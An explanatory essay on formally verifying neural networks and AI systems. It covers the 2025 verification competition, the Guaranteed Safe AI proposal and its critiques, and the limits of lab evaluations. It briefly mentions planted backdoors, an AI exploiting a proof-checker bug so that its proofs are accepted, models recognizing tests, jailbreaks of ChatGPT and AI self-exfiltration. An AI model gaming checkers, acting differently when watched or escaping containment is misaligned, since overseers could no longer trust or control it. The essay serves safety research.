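Suppose a network takes an input x between 0 and 1. One unit computes x, another computes 1 − x, and a third adds the two, so the sum is always 1. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit gets 0 to 1 for the first two and 0 to 2 for their sum, so it can't prove that the sum stays below 1.6. If it splits the inputs at 0.5, the computed range of the sum narrows to between 0.5 and 1.5 in each half, and the proof succeeds.

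Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of every input gives 32 cases for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs. For a small photograph with 3,072 color values, the number of cases has 925 digits. Practical verifiers avoid most of this work by tracking how units are related and choosing their splits carefully, but large networks are still difficult to verify.

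*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on the main contest between these tools. Seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems, including whether a network's estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life stay within a plausible range. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The largest network had 138 million learned numbers, or parameters, and some of the problems about it involved changing a single pixel.

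Language models use a more complicated design, the transformer. Two of the contest's image classifiers were built mainly on this design. The tools had to show that these classifiers' labels would stay the same if each color value changed by up to one step out of 255. The classifiers labeled only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly and had at most 76,000 parameters each. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, had 175 billion, about two million times as many.

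The contest also includes heuristics. One entrant, SobolBox, samples many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer calls this approach "high-confidence but unsound." SobolBox finished last, but it attempted only nine of the 25 problem sets, so its rank is weak evidence about how often it was wrong. For larger networks, another tool, NNV, can use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

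A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and no answer earned nothing. A tool should therefore have answered only if its chance of being wrong was below one in 16. But a false proof may go unpenalized, because the organizers often don't know the right answer. When tools give different answers, the organizers accept a claim of a violation only if it comes with a working counterexample. The 2025 contest included *SoundnessBench*, a set of problems designed to expose false proofs, since errors on the hardest problems could otherwise go unnoticed.

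Even a correct verifier may analyze a slightly different network from the one in use. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add terms can change the result of a long sum. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that current verification methods, which bound the output of an idealized network without rounding, don't ensure that the bounds hold for the deployed network. They conclude that none of the leading verifiers they know of guarantees the safety of deployed networks.

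A proof about a network's output also doesn't cover the effects of that output. In a report on a related competition, Sasaki and others (2026) distinguish problems that concern the network alone from those that include the machine it controls. A steering network could keep its angles within the permitted range at every moment and still steer the car off the road.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

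Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying formal methods to advanced AI in general. The group includes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their approach has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
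- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI or a particular output meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so the AI can remain a black box and nobody has to prove anything about its billions of parameters. For example, a language model might translate an old program into a more secure programming language. The specification would require the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model would cover the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Nobody uses a translation unless the verifier can prove that it meets the specification.

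Under the proposal's definition, a guarantee can be either a proved limit on error or an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate would become correct with unlimited computing. A developer has to stop computing at some point, and the estimate may still be too low then.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers can miss a serious fault, and a malicious developer could plant one that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger. An attacker may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. And any inference from tests assumes that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, which is especially doubtful for AI that changes the world it operates in.

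They compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of structures helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, because engineers don't prove that a finished bridge can't collapse. They rely on calculations, physical tests and generous safety margins.

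Proofs could also have political advantages. Outsiders could debate a published specification, and rival companies or countries could check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which depended on each side being able to verify the other's actions. They also expect verification to become cheaper over time, because developers could reuse specifications and tools, whereas thorough testing costs about as much for each new system.

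### Can anyone specify harm?

A chatbot's advice has no numerical safety limit comparable to a drug pump's maximum dose. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Verifying that a chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure of harm might work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable AI optimizes for it.

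Dalrymple and colleagues accept these difficulties but reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do. This is only partly convincing, because people can grade a chatbot's answers one at a time without agreeing on a definition of harm, while formal verification requires a definition first. Graders make mistakes, but they can recognize a kind of harm that nobody thought to write down.

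A better reply is that many useful specifications are narrower. It may be hard to define what counts as correctly recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image, but easy to state that a car must not hit anyone. The proposal also includes DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and chips that work only in permitted places. But these proofs would cover only the listed dangers. A synthesizer that blocks every sequence on a list might still make a dangerous variant that isn't on it. To exclude all dangerous sequences, the verifier would need a reliable model of how molecules cause disease.

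### Errors in the world model

Critics also object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification according to the model, then the probability that it does so in reality for n steps is at least

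$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 99% confidence over 10,000 steps, the world model's error rate per step, ε, has to be about one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming that through testing would take about three million independent checks without an error. A proof about the AI therefore still leaves the difficulty of demonstrating a very low failure rate, this time for the world model. The formula is pessimistic, since many modeling errors do no harm. Physical laws have also passed far more tests than any AI system, but a model of what people will do with a chatbot's answer has no such record.

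The proposal's world model would list everything a person might do rather than predict human behavior precisely, and the verifier would have to show that the AI is safe in every case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety similarly assumes the hardest reasonable braking by other drivers. With a longer list, the proof covers more situations but the system is less useful. If the list includes misusing ordinary information, a verifier might have to reject nearly every answer.

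Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. However, an AI might have an accurate model that people can't read or check, and a less capable system can do harm without predicting anything well. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is right, and engineers could then monitor the assumptions during use and switch to a simpler backup system when one fails, much as a braking controller can take over from a learned driving system. Switching to a backup would not help if the harm happened before anyone noticed the error.

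### What proofs can reach now

The least disputed objection is the scale of the problem. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) concludes that current models and methods don't allow strong assurances about the behavior of frontier systems, the most advanced AI models. Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who support the proposal, contributed to the document, so supporters and critics disagree mainly about what further research can achieve.

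*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, similarly notes that formal verification has serious trouble with large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. It adds that testing provides no formal guarantee, and that statistical verification suits uncertain AI systems better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Progress has been fastest in writing proofs. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described proof writing as highly specialized work that AI might soon automate. By late 2026, AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematical results. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can be enough to confirm it.

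This makes verified software much more practical, but it doesn't solve the problems of specification and world modeling. Mathematicians can agree on what a theorem states before anyone tries to prove it, but there is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe. The tools around the checker also matter more when an AI writes the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues note that reliable verification tools are especially important if the programmer is an adversary. An AI trained to get its proofs accepted could learn to exploit a bug like the one in IronFleet's tool, which approved any code after a crash.

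Work on world models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn models of their surroundings that verifiers can analyze. It cites research in which learned models had a measurable error and agents improved their behavior with a safety guarantee. These results support the idea that learning and proof can be combined, but they don't provide a verified model of society or human behavior.

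For now, proofs are most useful for the software around an AI. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions applying them to code that AI writes and to the measures that contain an AI system. It also suggests turning parts of what a network has learned into verified code, though this would work only for skills people can write down explicitly, such as steering a rocket, which rules out skills like recognizing a face.

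Security experts give this narrower kind of proof a fairly high priority. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work. Formal verification of security properties, such as an AI being unable to copy itself or data out of a system, ranked ninth in importance, while protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh.

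### The record of laboratory evaluations

AI laboratories decide whether to release a model mainly by testing it and by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke dangerous behavior. Outside testers do part of this work. Unlike proofs, these methods already apply to whole frontier models and don't need a formal definition of harm. They also produce specific examples of bad behavior, which developers can fix before release.

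There is little evidence about how accurate these evaluations are. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which testers examined in detail for several months. Users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release, so the testing had missed weaknesses that a large crowd could easily find. But this is a single case chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often evaluations are wrong. Measuring calibration would also require a prediction to compare with the outcome, such as the share of attacks that would succeed.

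The *Singapore Consensus* gives a more general reason for doubt. Simple choices in experimental design can greatly change the results of evaluations of an AI system's values. If two reasonable designs disagree widely, at least one of them is a poor guide to how the system behaves in use. Models that recognize when they are being tested make this problem worse.

Outside assessors can correct a company's bias in favor of its own product, but they face the same technical limits and may see less of the system. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that limited access and transparency often make safety assessments less effective, and calls for secure ways to give outsiders deeper access. Assessors can also have interests of their own. *AI Security Priorities*, which ranks audits highly, discloses that some of its researchers work for a company that sells red-teaming and audits. The ranking therefore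 deserves some caution, although it came from a wider group of experts.

Two related kinds of test have better records. Researchers rechecked the reported accuracy of defended image classifiers with stronger attacks, and they compared forecasts of a language model's worst response with later measurements. Release decisions allow fewer such comparisons. A dangerous failure may become public, but a correct approval attracts little attention, and if a laboratory never releases a model, nobody learns how it would have behaved in use.

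A laboratory would need 59 approved models in a row without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of its approvals are wrong. At six releases a year, that would take almost ten years, during which the models and tests would change completely. Laboratories could learn faster by publishing numerical forecasts before each release, such as how many successful attacks outsiders will report in the first month. One release could then provide dozens of predictions to score, though mostly about common failures rather than catastrophic ones.
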